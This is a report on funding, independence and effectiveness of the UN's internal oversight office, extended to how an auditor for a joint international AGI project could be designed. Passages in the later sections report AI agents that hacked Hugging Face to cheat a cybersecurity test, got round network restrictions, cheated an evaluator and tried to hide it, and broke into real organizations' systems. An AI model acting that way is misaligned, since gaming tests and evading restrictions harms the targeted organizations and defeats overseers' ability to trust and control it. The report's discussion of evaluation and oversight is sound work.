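| Regular budget | $26.3 million | 34.7% | 116 |
| Other assessed funds, chiefly for peacekeeping | $34.5 million | 45.6% | 130 |
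| Extrabudgetary funds | $15.0 million | 19.8% | 46 |

In 2002, the managers of the Oil-for-Food Programme stopped an audit by refusing to pay for it. No single department can do this to an audit funded from the regular or peacekeeping budget, because the General Assembly votes on both budgets and member states must pay their shares.

OIOS's extrabudgetary money comes from outside member states' compulsory payments to the UN, and much of it probably pays for work on bodies with their own funds, such as the refugee agency UNHCR. In the year to June 2025, OIOS issued 16 audits of UNHCR with 109 recommendations. A body that pays for its own audits can press for fewer or narrower ones, and some of the auditors' jobs depend on that money.

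Even the money that the Assembly approves for OIOS passes through officials whom OIOS audits. The Secretariat's budget staff prepare the proposal, and after the vote the Secretariat controls how quickly OIOS can hire. In 2023 a study found a critical shortage of OIOS investigators, and the Assembly approved extra positions. By mid-2025 hiring restrictions had kept OIOS from filling most of them, according to its *Activities of the Office of Internal Oversight Services* (2025).

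The IMF protects its evaluators' budget better. Under its terms of reference, the IEO prepares its own budget separately from management's process, and the Executive Board approves it. Management therefore can't cut the IEO's budget as part of general savings, although the Board can. INT may lack this protection if the World Bank managing director's administrative role extends to its budget.

### Five people who advise on the budget

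The Independent Audit Advisory Committee is supposed to make up for some of this weakness at the UN. Its five members must come from different countries and have recent senior experience in finance, audit or other oversight work. Governments nominate candidates, and the Assembly appoints members from a list that preferably has at least ten names. Members serve for three years and can be reappointed once.

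The committee's members receive travel expenses but no salary, and may not take instructions from any government. Under the terms of reference that the United Nations published in 2024, former senior Secretariat officials must wait five years before joining the committee, and members must wait five years after leaving it before working in the Secretariat. The rules on later employment are stricter for these part-time advisers than for the head of the office.

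Suresh R. Sharma chairs the Independent Audit Advisory Committee and Jeanette Franzel is vice-chair. The other members are Eric O. Osae and two who joined in 2026, Sylvia P. Mendoza Elguea and Denis Strizheusov, according to the United Nations' *Independent Audit Advisory Committee Holds Seventy-Third Session, 18-20 February*.

The committee compares the budget proposal with the OIOS workplan and sends its advice to the ACABQ, which considers the grades of posts and other costs before the Assembly decides. The committee has no vote and cannot protect the office's funding. It can tell governments when it thinks the office has too little money, as it had done for investigations in several earlier years.

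### The cash shortage and UN80

The UN's Controller blamed its cash shortage partly on unpredictable payments from member governments, according to the United Nations. The shortage slowed OIOS well before anyone proposed cutting its posts. Its auditors aim to cover high risks every three years and medium risks every five, but by 2025 they needed longer. They planned 41 reports for 2024 and issued 37, nine of them late. Its evaluators skipped some of the follow-up reviews they normally do three years after an evaluation. They also relied more on data collected remotely, which made it harder to hear from the people UN programmes serve.

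In May 2025, governments discussing the OIOS programme for 2026 expressed "strong support" for its work, according to the Committee for Programme and Coordination's *Draft report* (2025). That September, Secretary-General Guterres sent out revised budgets under UN80, his drive to cut costs and reorganize the UN. They reduced regular-budget posts by 18.8 per cent and total resources by 15.1 per cent, according to *UN Revises 2026 Programme Budget Estimates, Responds to UN80 Initiative*, a news item from the Canadian think tank IISD.

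OIOS lost 20 of its 116 regular-budget posts under the plan, or 17 per cent, a slightly smaller share than the UN as a whole lost. With the peacekeeping account included, it lost the 41 posts mentioned earlier, or 15.5 per cent. These figures don't suggest that Guterres was punishing the office. He applied a general target to it, as he did to the departments it checks.

OIOS cut a smaller share of its investigation posts than of its audit posts because it thought misconduct cases mattered more to the UN's reputation and operations. The Independent Audit Advisory Committee reported that internal audit lost 21 of 113 posts and investigations lost 13 of 97. The choice was defensible, since a complaint of sexual abuse cannot wait for next year's plan. But an audit can catch weak controls before anyone exploits them, so cutting auditors may eventually create more work for investigators.

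OIOS expects to complete 41 audits on the peacekeeping account in the year from July 2026, compared with the 48 it would have carried out if all its posts had been filled. If all 48 covered high risks, a three-year cycle would contain 144 audits, which would take about three and a half years at 41 a year. The extra six months matter because some UN missions change a great deal in that time, and some close.

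Investigators face similar pressure. They received a record 2,051 cases in 2025, 11 per cent more than in 2024, and OIOS expects the restructuring to produce still more complaints. In the year to June 2025, OIOS assigned for investigation only 241 of the 1,036 reports of misconduct unrelated to peace operations, and referred or redirected 508 to other UN departments or other organizations. Sending minor cases to managers is sensible, but a short-staffed office will be tempted to classify more cases as minor.

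There is a fair case for including OIOS in the cuts. Auditors who ask other departments to economize would look hypocritical if they were exempt, and OIOS did become more efficient with limited staff, shortening its average investigation from 15.8 months in March 2024 to 10.6 by early 2026. But the backlog kept growing, and restructuring creates new risks as experienced staff leave and duties change hands. An equal percentage cut therefore falls hardest on an office whose workload is rising.

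### Leaving the restructured departments alone

The most worrying effect of UN80 on OIOS was a change in what the office examined. For 2026, its auditors planned to shift work away from some functions in the areas immediately affected by the reforms and return to them in 2027. They wanted to give managers room to reorganize and let the new controls settle before testing them.

Auditors often, and reasonably, postpone the audit of a department that is about to merge, because the findings may be out of date when they appear. But the managers of those departments would get a year with less scrutiny when mistakes were most likely. The Independent Audit Advisory Committee warned that the transition might bring new or greater risks, and advised OIOS to keep watching these areas and to change its plan if necessary.

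The committee was less firm about money. In June 2025 it endorsed the original budget. In October it did not object to the loss of 41 posts, although it said OIOS might need more resources in future. In February 2026 it supported an 11.7 per cent cut in the peacekeeping part of the budget "at this time", but said it remained concerned about investigations. The members may reasonably have thought that opposing a cut already applied across the UN would achieve nothing. Still, governments that read only the committee's conclusion would have seen its support for the cut but not its concerns, which were set out separately.

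OIOS reported to the Assembly in August 2025 and February 2026 that no "inappropriate" limits on the scope of its work had impeded it. Both statements may well be accurate, as nobody had refused it files or forbidden an audit. But the August report also described unfilled posts and longer audit cycles. The section on obstruction covers interference with particular pieces of work, so a government that read only that section would have missed these problems, which were the office's main difficulty.

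### What governments and the public may read

Since June 2013, OIOS has published its internal audit reports 30 days after sending them to managers. It also publishes its evaluations under a later General Assembly resolution, 69/253. Governments can request the original reports under resolution 59/272, though the head of OIOS may edit or withhold them.

This discretion keeps the decision away from the managers whom a report criticizes, but the public may learn little about why a report is withheld. An early 2026 audit of waste management in the peacekeeping mission in the Central African Republic made 11 recommendations, more than any of the nine reports listed alongside it. OIOS lists the audit as withheld without giving a reason, though there may be a good one, such as the safety of the mission's staff.

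Most OIOS reports come from investigations, and the office leaves those off its public list, so withheld audits are a small part of what the public cannot see. In 2025 it issued 487 reports on peace operations, of which 421 were investigation reports, according to OIOS's *Activities of the Office of Internal Oversight Services on peace operations* (2026). The office's annual reports describe a few of the cases without names. In one case, a staff member took money from members of the public, supposedly to invest in UN projects, and held meetings in UN offices to make the scheme look genuine. The victims lost more than $1 million.

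OIOS sent the reports on this and similar cases to the UN's human resources office "for appropriate action", and the account ends there. Secrecy at that stage protects staff who have not yet had a chance to respond. But if the summaries never record the outcome, governments cannot tell from them whether the Secretariat punished anyone.

The World Bank makes its debarments public and agreed to publish edited INT reports, so outsiders can learn more about what happens to a corrupt contractor than they can learn from OIOS summaries about what happens to a corrupt official.

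OIOS is also cautious about disclosing criticism of itself. Its *Terms of Reference Final Capping Review* (2024) sets the rules for the final outside assessment that was meant to inform the Assembly's five-yearly review. The head of OIOS chooses the assessors and comments on their draft. The full report goes to the Secretary-General and the audit committee, and only an executive summary "may be shared publicly". The assessors reach their own conclusions and may not have worked for the office in the previous three years. But the head of OIOS has the most at stake in the assessment, and OIOS auditors would probably question the same arrangement in any other department.

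The assessment was due by 30 June 2025, but in August 2025 OIOS still expected to finish it within the next twelve months. The Assembly therefore did not have it when it adopted its April 2025 resolution.

### Why nearly every recommendation succeeds on paper

In the year to June 2025, managers outside peace operations accepted 573 of the 576 recommendations that OIOS made to them, or 99.5 per cent. More than 90 per cent of its recommendations are eventually implemented and about 6 per cent are closed without implementation, according to OIOS's *Activities of the Office of Internal Oversight Services* (2024). These high rates are little guide to whether managers follow advice when doing so is difficult for them.

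A manager can accept a recommendation and then do nothing about it for years. Acceptance rates may also reflect how auditors choose and word their advice. The Joint Inspection Unit had an average acceptance rate of 76.5 per cent for system-wide recommendations made between 2015 and 2022. Its inspectors often propose rules for many organizations at once, which are harder to agree to than a correction to one office's records, so OIOS's higher rate does not prove that it is timid.

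One of the three refusals in 2024/25 came from UN-Habitat, the housing agency. OIOS had asked it to make sure that its partner organizations documented all the spending they charged to projects and followed procurement rules. UN-Habitat declined because of limited resources.

The 90 per cent figure counts recommendations that managers eventually carry out. The Board of Auditors, the UN's external auditor, uses a tougher measure, the share of its outstanding recommendations that managers carry out within a year. For the Secretariat, that share was 40 per cent in 2023. A similar calculation for OIOS gives about 45 per cent. It had 1,209 recommendations open on 1 July 2024 and closed 715 of them over the next year, but up to 168 of those were closed without being implemented, which leaves about 550. Managers therefore seem to treat the two sets of auditors much alike, and the difference between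 90 and 45 per cent comes mainly from the time allowed.

OIOS recently changed how it writes recommendations so that managers can carry them out within 24 months, and it expects this to raise the implementation rate. The change may make the recommendations clearer and more realistic. But the rate would also rise if OIOS avoided problems that take more than two years to fix, which include some of the most important.

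### How old advice disappears

After the audit committee pressed management and OIOS about recommendations that had stayed open for many years, the backlog shrank quickly. Secretariat departments and missions had 225 open recommendations from 2021 or earlier in June 2024, and 41 a year later. During that year, OIOS closed 131 recommendations of that age that had not been fully implemented. A few of these may have concerned bodies outside the Secretariat, but such closures seem to account for roughly seven in ten of the 184 recommendations that were no longer open.

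Some closures were reasonable because departments had merged, a later audit had taken up the subject, or managers had done most of what OIOS had asked. The most common reason, in 61 of the 131 cases, was that the recommendation was difficult to implement or could no longer be acted on. A manager who dislikes a recommendation can sometimes bring this about by waiting. Judging whether the backlog is improving therefore requires knowing how many old recommendations managers carried out, as well as how many remain.

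Advice with consequences for particular people is likely to wait longest. OIOS calls a recommendation "critical" if it needs management's immediate attention. In June 2024 seven of the nine open critical recommendations (78 per cent) were overdue, compared with about 48 per cent of all open recommendations. Nine is a small number, but one would expect critical recommendations to be overdue less often than others.

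One of the nine concerned the UN force in Abyei, a territory that Sudan and South Sudan both claim. OIOS had found irregularities in a contract for managing the force's camps, and asked the acting head of mission to establish by 30 April 2024 who was accountable for breaking the rules and for possible losses. That meant deciding which colleague was at fault, a harder task than rewriting a procedure. Peace operations had one critical recommendation open in June 2024, and none were added or closed over the next year. The one still open in June 2025 must therefore be the Abyei recommendation, by then 14 months late.

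OIOS also rarely labels a recommendation critical. In the year to June 2025, it made 1,090 recommendations to the Secretariat and its peace operations and labeled none of them critical, though it issued seven critical ones to UNHCR. The Secretariat may have had no problem that serious, but OIOS had recently begun to score its recommendations with criteria from the Secretariat's risk management framework, so management now helps define what counts as critical.

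### What the rates leave out

An implementation rate counts all recommendations equally, although they require very different things. Of the 761 recommendations OIOS made on peace operations in 2025, 400 came from investigations and went to the UN's management department or its lawyers "for review and appropriate action". Officials could presumably satisfy such a request by reviewing the case and deciding to do nothing. If so, more than half of the 761 could count as implemented without any change that a victim or a member state would notice.

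The rates also omit advice that contains no formal recommendations. In February 2025, OIOS gave the Secretary-General's office an advisory report on how the Secretariat recruits senior leaders, the subject of OIOS's worst quarrel with Ban Ki-moon. The OIOS list of reports shows no recommendations for it. Such a report may persuade senior officials better than a public rebuke, but without recommendations to track, nobody can later measure whether they followed the advice.

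The money recovered through OIOS's work is also an incomplete measure of its value. In the year to June 2025, OIOS identified about $4.2 million that the UN and its agencies could recover, and reported that they had recovered about $126,000. The year before, the figures were $3.0 million and $2.6 million. Recoveries were low in 2025 partly because managers need months to collect overpayments. These sums leave out the losses that OIOS audits prevent, which nobody can measure reliably, and the value of its sexual abuse investigations, which is not financial. A government looking for savings might overlook this and conclude that OIOS does not pay for itself, since even the larger sums are tiny beside the cost of the office.

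Which departments have left old advice unheeded is more informative than the overall rate. In June 2025 the UN's technology office had the most long-outstanding recommendations, 32, meaning those open for more than two years or more than a year past their deadline. The Department of Management Strategy, Policy and Compliance, which helps set the rules that other departments must follow, was second with 28. OIOS said that the technology problems needed more concerted action and attention from senior leaders. It can publish such figures every year, but only the Secretary-General can order those departments to act, and only governments can put pressure on him to do so.

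## What do proposals for a joint international AGI project say about auditing its management?

Several groups have proposed designs for a joint AGI project. The more detailed plans specify who would own the project, how governments would vote and who would run it, but they include much less about who would audit its managers.

### One project for the whole world

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would enforce a global moratorium on all other advanced AI development. The abstract describes MAGIC as exclusive, safety-focused, highly secure and collectively supported by its members, who would share the benefits equitably. It does not list a check on the consortium's managers among these features. The paper also sets aside the question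 of whether governments would agree to the moratorium.

The policy paper *Taking control* (2023) presents the same consortium as a way to give the world "democratic oversight" of dangerous AI. Oversight here means that governments control AI by controlling the only project. The project would work in closed facilities on an isolated network, with security clearances and strict access rules. These rules would make theft harder, but they would also keep out most of the people who might notice bad management. Since MAGIC would have no rivals, nobody could compare its safety record with another laboratory's.

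A later paper, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), recommends internal audit "beyond standard government oversight" to examine how the project manages its risks. It calls for a team independent of the staff who manage those risks to estimate the probability of catastrophe at each stage of development. It lists "internal power grabs" among the emergencies to plan for. The paper seems to be about a single government's project, because it recommends tracking adversaries' progress. The owners of a joint project would also have to agree on whose auditors to trust.

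### Forethought: votes in proportion to money

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is much more specific. The philosopher Will MacAskill wrote it as a work in progress and expects to be wrong about many details, but he thinks concrete proposals are easier to criticise. His model is Intelsat, which governments founded in the 1960s to own a global satellite communications system. He and Rose Hadshar had argued in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) that Intelsat was a better model than the Manhattan Project or CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, because people will probably use AGI mainly for commercial purposes.

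The plan has nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The last four matter because they help make advanced chips. Other countries could buy in later, and MacAskill would encourage China to do so. A board of governors would represent every country with more than 1 per cent of the investment. The project would hire one or more AI companies to develop AGI.

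Votes would be proportional to equity. The United States would hold 52 per cent, and the other eight founders would share 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that agree not to train the most advanced models themselves, and later investors could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Most decisions would need a simple majority. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

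The draft treaty attached to the note provides for no auditor, inspector or evaluator of the project. However, a member that wanted to train its own very large model (one needing more than 10<sup>27</sup> arithmetic operations) would need the project's permission and would have to accept its oversight.

Adding an auditor would presumably take a simple majority, because it is not on the treaty's list of major decisions. The United States could then appoint an auditor alone, or refuse to have one, because the other members would hold only 48 per cent of the vote. Half of the computing would be on American soil, and MacAskill's examples of contractors are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so an auditor's most awkward findings could easily concern an American company.

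The voting rules also have a flaw that would weaken the other members further. Companies and individuals may buy equity but get no votes. If they bought the whole 23 per cent, countries would hold the other 77 per cent, and the American share of the votes would be 52/77, or 67.5 per cent, just over two-thirds. Under MacAskill's summary of the plan, major decisions would still require the founders' agreement, but the draft treaty leaves that condition out, so the United States could then take even major decisions alone. This is probably a slip, as the summary gives the American share of votes as a flat 52 per cent.

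MacAskill worries that the United States might take over the project once it has AGI, and he proposes physical safeguards against that. Leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allows, the project would also encrypt the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and divide them among the founders, two-thirds of whom would have to agree to unlock them. But without an auditor, a government deciding when to use a kill switch would depend on what the managers and the contractor chose to report.

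### A European laboratory with its own audit boards

*Building CERN for AI* (2025), by Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes a public laboratory to build trustworthy general-purpose AI. The founding members would be the countries of the European Union and the European Economic Area, plus the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada, and they would spend €30–35 billion in the first three years. Petropoulos and colleagues expect the laboratory to handle increasingly capable and dangerous systems, though it is not explicitly an AGI project.

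Each country would have a political representative on a governing board, with votes partly weighted by investment. The board would appoint the Executive Director and could replace them. It would receive quarterly reports but stay out of daily operations, because the planners feared that governments would otherwise steer money towards their own industries. The board would operate "without formal external oversight".

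Two boards of independent experts would check management. One of them, the Mission Alignment Board, would be protected from management influence. It would conduct internal audits of strategic matters and publish parts of them. Its members would propose their own successors, whom the governing board would have to approve. This would keep the Executive Director out of the choice, but a board that proposes its own successors may become set in its views.

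The Scaling and Deployment Board would be outside the Executive Director's authority and would audit the laboratory's safety framework, the rules that tighten security as models become more capable. But it would also help write the framework and share responsibility with the Director of Security for making sure staff follow it every day. If an audit found that staff had ignored the rules, the board would be reporting partly on its own failure. OIOS partly avoids this conflict because managers are responsible for acting on its advice.

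### ITER's two kinds of audit

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, is the closest working precedent for a joint AGI project because it is expensive, technically risky and owned jointly by rival governments. Its seven members are the European Union (through its atomic energy body, Euratom), China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. The comparison has limits, since a fusion reactor can't be quickly copied and stolen, and ITER's members build most of the parts in their own countries.

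The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006) puts the project under a Council of its members, which appoints a Director-General for five years, renewable once for up to five more. One of the two bodies that check the management is the Financial Audit Board, which has one person from each member, appointed by the Council for three years and renewable once. It examines the accounts and whether the financial management has been sound. In its opinion on the 2023 accounts, published by the ITER Organization, the board reported reasonable assurance that the transactions were legal and regular.

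Every two years the Council must also appoint a Management Assessor to judge whether managers have run the project effectively and with a sensible number of staff. The assessor may not take instructions from any member and reports only to the Council. The agreement gives the assessor "full access to personnel, books and records", subject to ITER's rules on sensitive information. The Council sets the scope of each assessment, and the agreement does not require it to publish the result.

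The voting rules make it easier for the Council to appoint an assessor than to act on an assessment. If members can't reach consensus on appointing the assessor or the audit board, they can hold a vote weighted to reflect their contributions, so one government can't necessarily stop an assessment. But replacing the Director-General requires unanimity, so any one government can keep him in office even after a bad assessment.

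| | Forethought's plan | CERN for AI | ITER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Nine founders, others may buy in | EU and European Economic Area countries, UK, Switzerland, Canada | Euratom and six countries |
| Votes | By equity: US 52%, other founders 15%, the rest 33% | Partly by investment; major decisions need a weighted supermajority | Unanimity on the most important matters; otherwise consensus or votes weighted by contribution |
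| Who runs it | Contracted companies, under a board of governors | Executive Director | Director-General |
| Who checks the managers | No one specified | Two expert boards | Financial Audit Board and Management Assessor |

### The assessment of 2013

The third assessment was by far the harshest. A team under William Madia, who had directed two American national laboratories, found that ITER's leadership was weak and lacked "a sense of urgency". The expected completion date had already slipped from 2016 to 2020, and the estimated cost had tripled to at least €16 billion. According to Science (2014), the assessment described day-to-day management as inflexible and top-heavy, partly because the nationalities of the staff had to match each member's share of the funding. A source told the journal that the assessment also urged the Council to replace the Director-General, Osamu Motojima, sooner.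 His term ran until June 2015.

The assessors also criticised the Council, saying that political considerations often swayed its votes and that it acted only on unanimous decisions, with a devastating effect on cost and schedule. The agreement requires unanimity for only some matters, so the members had apparently given each other vetoes that it did not require.

On 13 February 2014 the Council accepted the report's conclusions and recommendations, then restricted the report to a few senior managers and Council members. Its chair, Robert Iotti, said the Council feared that outsiders who did not know the ITER agreement would read the report as evidence of "a major failure". Someone leaked the executive summary to the *New Yorker*, which published it. The summary warned that the project "is in a malaise and could drift out of control".

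By June, according to Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* (2014), Iotti said that ITER was carrying out all 11 recommendations. It would choose Motojima's successor by the end of the year and cut the number of senior managers by at least half. Motojima said he agreed with the recommendations. In April, US Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the subcommittee that funded the American share, had threatened to delete the $150 million requested for the next year. The Department of Energy's *Report on the U.S. Participation in the ITER Project* (2016) recommended that the US stay in until fiscal year 2018 and then reassess, on condition that ITER kept making progress, managed its risks more openly and reformed its management.

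It is hard to establish how much the leak contributed to the reform. The Council had accepted the findings before Feinstein's threat, and Iotti attributed the response to a change of attitude on the Council. But an Indian team had raised many of the same problems in 2011, and no comparable reform followed. The leak also gave legislators who controlled the money specific failings to ask about. An AGI project would have much stronger reasons than ITER to keep its assessments secret, and its members' parliaments could not rely on a leak to learn what the assessments found.

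### Who checks AI companies now

A joint project that contracted its work to an existing company would inherit that company's current outside checks, which are new and mostly voluntary. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own, hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated with another non-profit, Redwood Research, and published its findings in August. METR does not accept payment for such work, though the companies give it access to their models.

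METR has been willing to criticise the companies that host it. In May 2026 it published a review of the section on automated research in a risk report by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models (METR 2026). METR found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and imprecise questions. Anthropic still decided how to respond to the criticism.

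In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly promised to do the same. The next month Anthropic gave six METR researchers laptops, office space and roughly the access its own risk staff have, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories but can't veto publication, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. In one respect these terms are better than those of the IMF's evaluators, because the exceptions include nothing like IMF management's "zone of privacy".

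Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replied that banks get whole teams and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" (Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). The bigger difference is that Anthropic's arrangement is voluntary, whereas a bank cannot send its examiners away. Anthropic also pays its other embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, and the two companies already run a joint business group.

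OpenAI signed narrow agreements with METR and three other assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research, for example, has six people there for four months to look for signs that models are covertly working against their developers. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall well short of Altman's pledge, because none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

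Employees' reluctance to talk may be a bigger problem than the terms. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who, Mowshowitz writes, had been closely involved with the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), and one said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, outsiders who rely on staff to tell them where to look will learn less if staff believe the researchers' account.

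On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies committed to internal controls, an internal team to test them, "an independent external auditor or evaluator" and a committee of independent directors to receive the reports. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the wording. The accord names no auditor, and the government will not appoint a common one, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, so a company could ignore it without breaking the law. It does allow that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

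Even a well-protected auditor would face a technical limit that the UN's auditors do not. An auditor can usually establish whether a contract followed the rules, but Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult" to be sure that test results reveal much about how a model will behave outside the test.

### Would a joint project be wise, or likely?

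MacAskill tentatively favours an international project but gives arguments against it. It could be more bureaucratic than an American government project, so competitors might overtake it, or incompetent decisions might lead to AI taking control. Having more participants would also make secrets harder to keep. Compared with well-regulated private companies, an international project would concentrate power and might slow innovation. It would be less legitimate than a UN-led project and less likely to include China, which could cause a race or a conflict.

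Critics who fear bureaucracy will see an oversight office as another source of delay, while those worried about concentrated power have a strong reason to want one. Some argue that keeping AGI in companies, with shareholders in many countries and stronger corporate governance, is more practical than creating a new intergovernmental body, especially if AGI arrives soon.

For now, governments show little interest in a joint project. The American approach is the accord, and Basu (2026) summed up its message in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". In Europe, a European Commission source told Science|Business, a news service on research policy, that member states would struggle to agree on one location for a CERN-like facility because AI is so sensitive. The Commission has instead announced a Resource for AI Science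 in Europe, which the Centre for Future Generations thinks could become the research hub of its proposed laboratory if the Commission designs it well. A critic writing in Science|Business (*The European Commission is playing with words*) thought the Commission's initiatives fell far short of what is needed.

MacAskill concedes that some of the threats other countries might use to bring Washington into a joint project, such as withholding chip-making equipment, are "far outside the current realm of likelihood". He expects them to become more likely if governments come to believe that AGI is close and that whoever builds it first could disempower the rest. He wants a worked-out plan ready before then, because governments would be negotiating in a hurry.

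## How could member states build an oversight office for a joint AGI project?

No group of governments has built an oversight office for a joint AGI project, so any design for one is partly guesswork. The history of OIOS, INT and the IEO shows fairly well how rules on hiring, dismissal and money work, but it is less useful for planning audits that must be done quickly or in secret. It also cannot confirm that a particular voting threshold or deadline would work for a project that does not exist.

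### What differs from a bank or a secretariat

Events at a joint AGI project would move much faster than at the UN. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal tests got round network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts, from a UN scientific panel's brief, that engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but understood its significance only after an audit in July. Two months would be quick for an OIOS investigation, which took 10.6 months on average in early 2026. But AI developers release a major model roughly every 110 days, according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025).

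The auditors would also review more than contracts and accounts. Gomez and colleagues classify evidence into four kinds, which the table lists from least to most sensitive.

| Evidence | Examples | What auditors cannot judge without it |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organization charts, board minutes, safety policies | Who is responsible for a decision |
| Procedural | Written procedures, system documentation, test methods | Whether the controls are well designed |
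| Operational | Interviews, incident records, internal messages | Whether staff follow the procedures |
| Technical | Model weights, system logs, test results | How the model behaves and whether its security works |

The volume of technical evidence would make auditing difficult. After OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found three cases, later four, in which its models had broken into real organizations' systems. At ten minutes per transcript, reading them all would take one person 23,500 hours, or about 13 years of full-time work. Auditors would have to search with software, probably including AI, and someone would have to check that software.

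Secrecy would be tighter than at the Bank, because anyone who copied the model's weights would have most of what the members had paid for. Members would probably also share power less equally. Under Forethought's plan, the United States would have 52 per cent of the votes and half of the project's computing power on its soil, so it could shut auditors out of a building, as Iraq once kept OIOS investigators out of the country.

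### Who nominates the head, and who approves

The UN Secretary-General proposes one candidate to head OIOS, whom the General Assembly approves, while the IMF's Board chooses the head of its evaluation office itself. According to an annex to the World Bank's *Terms of Reference of the Audit Committee* (2026), a selection committee draws up a shortlist of at least three candidates to head INT. The committee has three senior managers, one of whom is the chair, and two members of the Board's Audit Committee. The Audit Committee then sends the shortlist and its views to the President, who chooses. Managers therefore have a majority on the selection committee, though INT may one day have to investigate them.

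A joint project could keep management out of choosing the head of its oversight office. A search panel of outside auditors and AI specialists would propose three names, and the governing body would choose one. This is supported by experience at the UN, where Secretaries-General have usually got the head of OIOS they proposed, so the power to nominate is close to the power to appoint. It is an inference that an AGI project's director would misuse that power, as no Secretary-General is known to have chosen a weak head of OIOS on purpose.

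The drawback is delay, since governments may bargain for months over three names. The UN has been slow even with one nominee. In late 2014 the General Assembly urged the Secretary-General to find the next head of OIOS in good time, but it approved her only after her predecessor had left.

### The voting rule

Suppose a project has nine members, one of which has 52 per cent of the votes because it pays the most. If a simple majority of the weighted votes is enough, that member can appoint the head of the oversight office alone. If each member has one vote, any five can appoint someone whom the largest contributor will not let into its data centres. If both majorities are required, the largest member can block a candidate but cannot appoint one alone.

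The likely drawback of a double majority is deadlock. To limit the harm, member states could have a deputy take over automatically with the head's full powers and protection against dismissal, which acting heads of OIOS have lacked.

Starting an audit should be much easier than removing the auditor, because an unnecessary audit does less harm than a wrongful dismissal. Any two of the nine members might be able to request an audit, while removing the head might take six, with one vote each, so that any four could protect her. Requested audits should be capped, however, at perhaps a quarter of the office's working time. Under the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's terms of reference, the head must adjust the work programme to accommodate evaluations that the Board initiates, and without a cap a determined majority could use such a rule to keep the office too busy to choose its own subjects.

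Letting members veto audits would be worse than deadlock over an appointment. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, gives each member of its council, initially the United States and China, a veto over its technical body's decisions. If a joint project applied the same rule to audits, its most powerful members could block any that concerned them.

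### Term length against the project's pace

At one major release every 110 days, a five-year term would cover 16 or 17 releases, so a head who understood the technology when she was appointed could be out of date halfway through. But with a two-year term she would start looking for her next job almost at once, a problem the UN's inspectors found even with longer terms. Member states might do better to appoint the head for a single term of four or five years, and have technical specialists serve under her for a year or two before returning to research.

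The term should end on a calendar date. If it ended when the project reached a technical milestone, the director could shorten it by declaring success early.

A vacancy at the head of the office would matter more than it does at the UN. The World Bank's Integrity Vice Presidency had an acting head for almost four months in 2026, about the time between two major AI releases. The members could choose each successor six months early to work alongside the outgoing head. They would pay two salaries for half a year, and managers might start to ignore the outgoing head.

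### Removal for cause, and the security clearance

The annex to the Audit Committee's terms also covers dismissal, which INT's pages don't mention. The committee must hear the grounds before the President removes the head of INT early, but it cannot block the removal. OIOS has the safest rule of the three offices, which requires both a cause and the members' approval.

Copying the OIOS rule on removing its head would not be enough for an AGI project. The office's auditors would need security clearances, and if one government issued them, it could remove the head by withdrawing her clearance, without a vote or a stated cause. None of the three offices has faced this problem, so the remedy suggested here is an inference. The members could agree that losing a clearance suspends the head for at most 30 days, while judges from three member states examine the evidence in private. Her deputy would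 take over the same day so that audits could continue.

Governments would dislike showing intelligence to foreign judges, so this may be the hardest term to negotiate, but the protection against dismissal would be weak if the judges could not see that intelligence.

### Later jobs

In the earlier example, a critical report reduced its author's chance of getting a job worth four years' pay by 20 percentage points, an expected loss of 0.8 years' pay. AI companies can pay several times as much as international organizations. If one offered her five times her salary for four years, the job would be worth 20 years' pay, and the same fall in her chances would be an expected loss of 0.20 × 20 = 4 years' pay.

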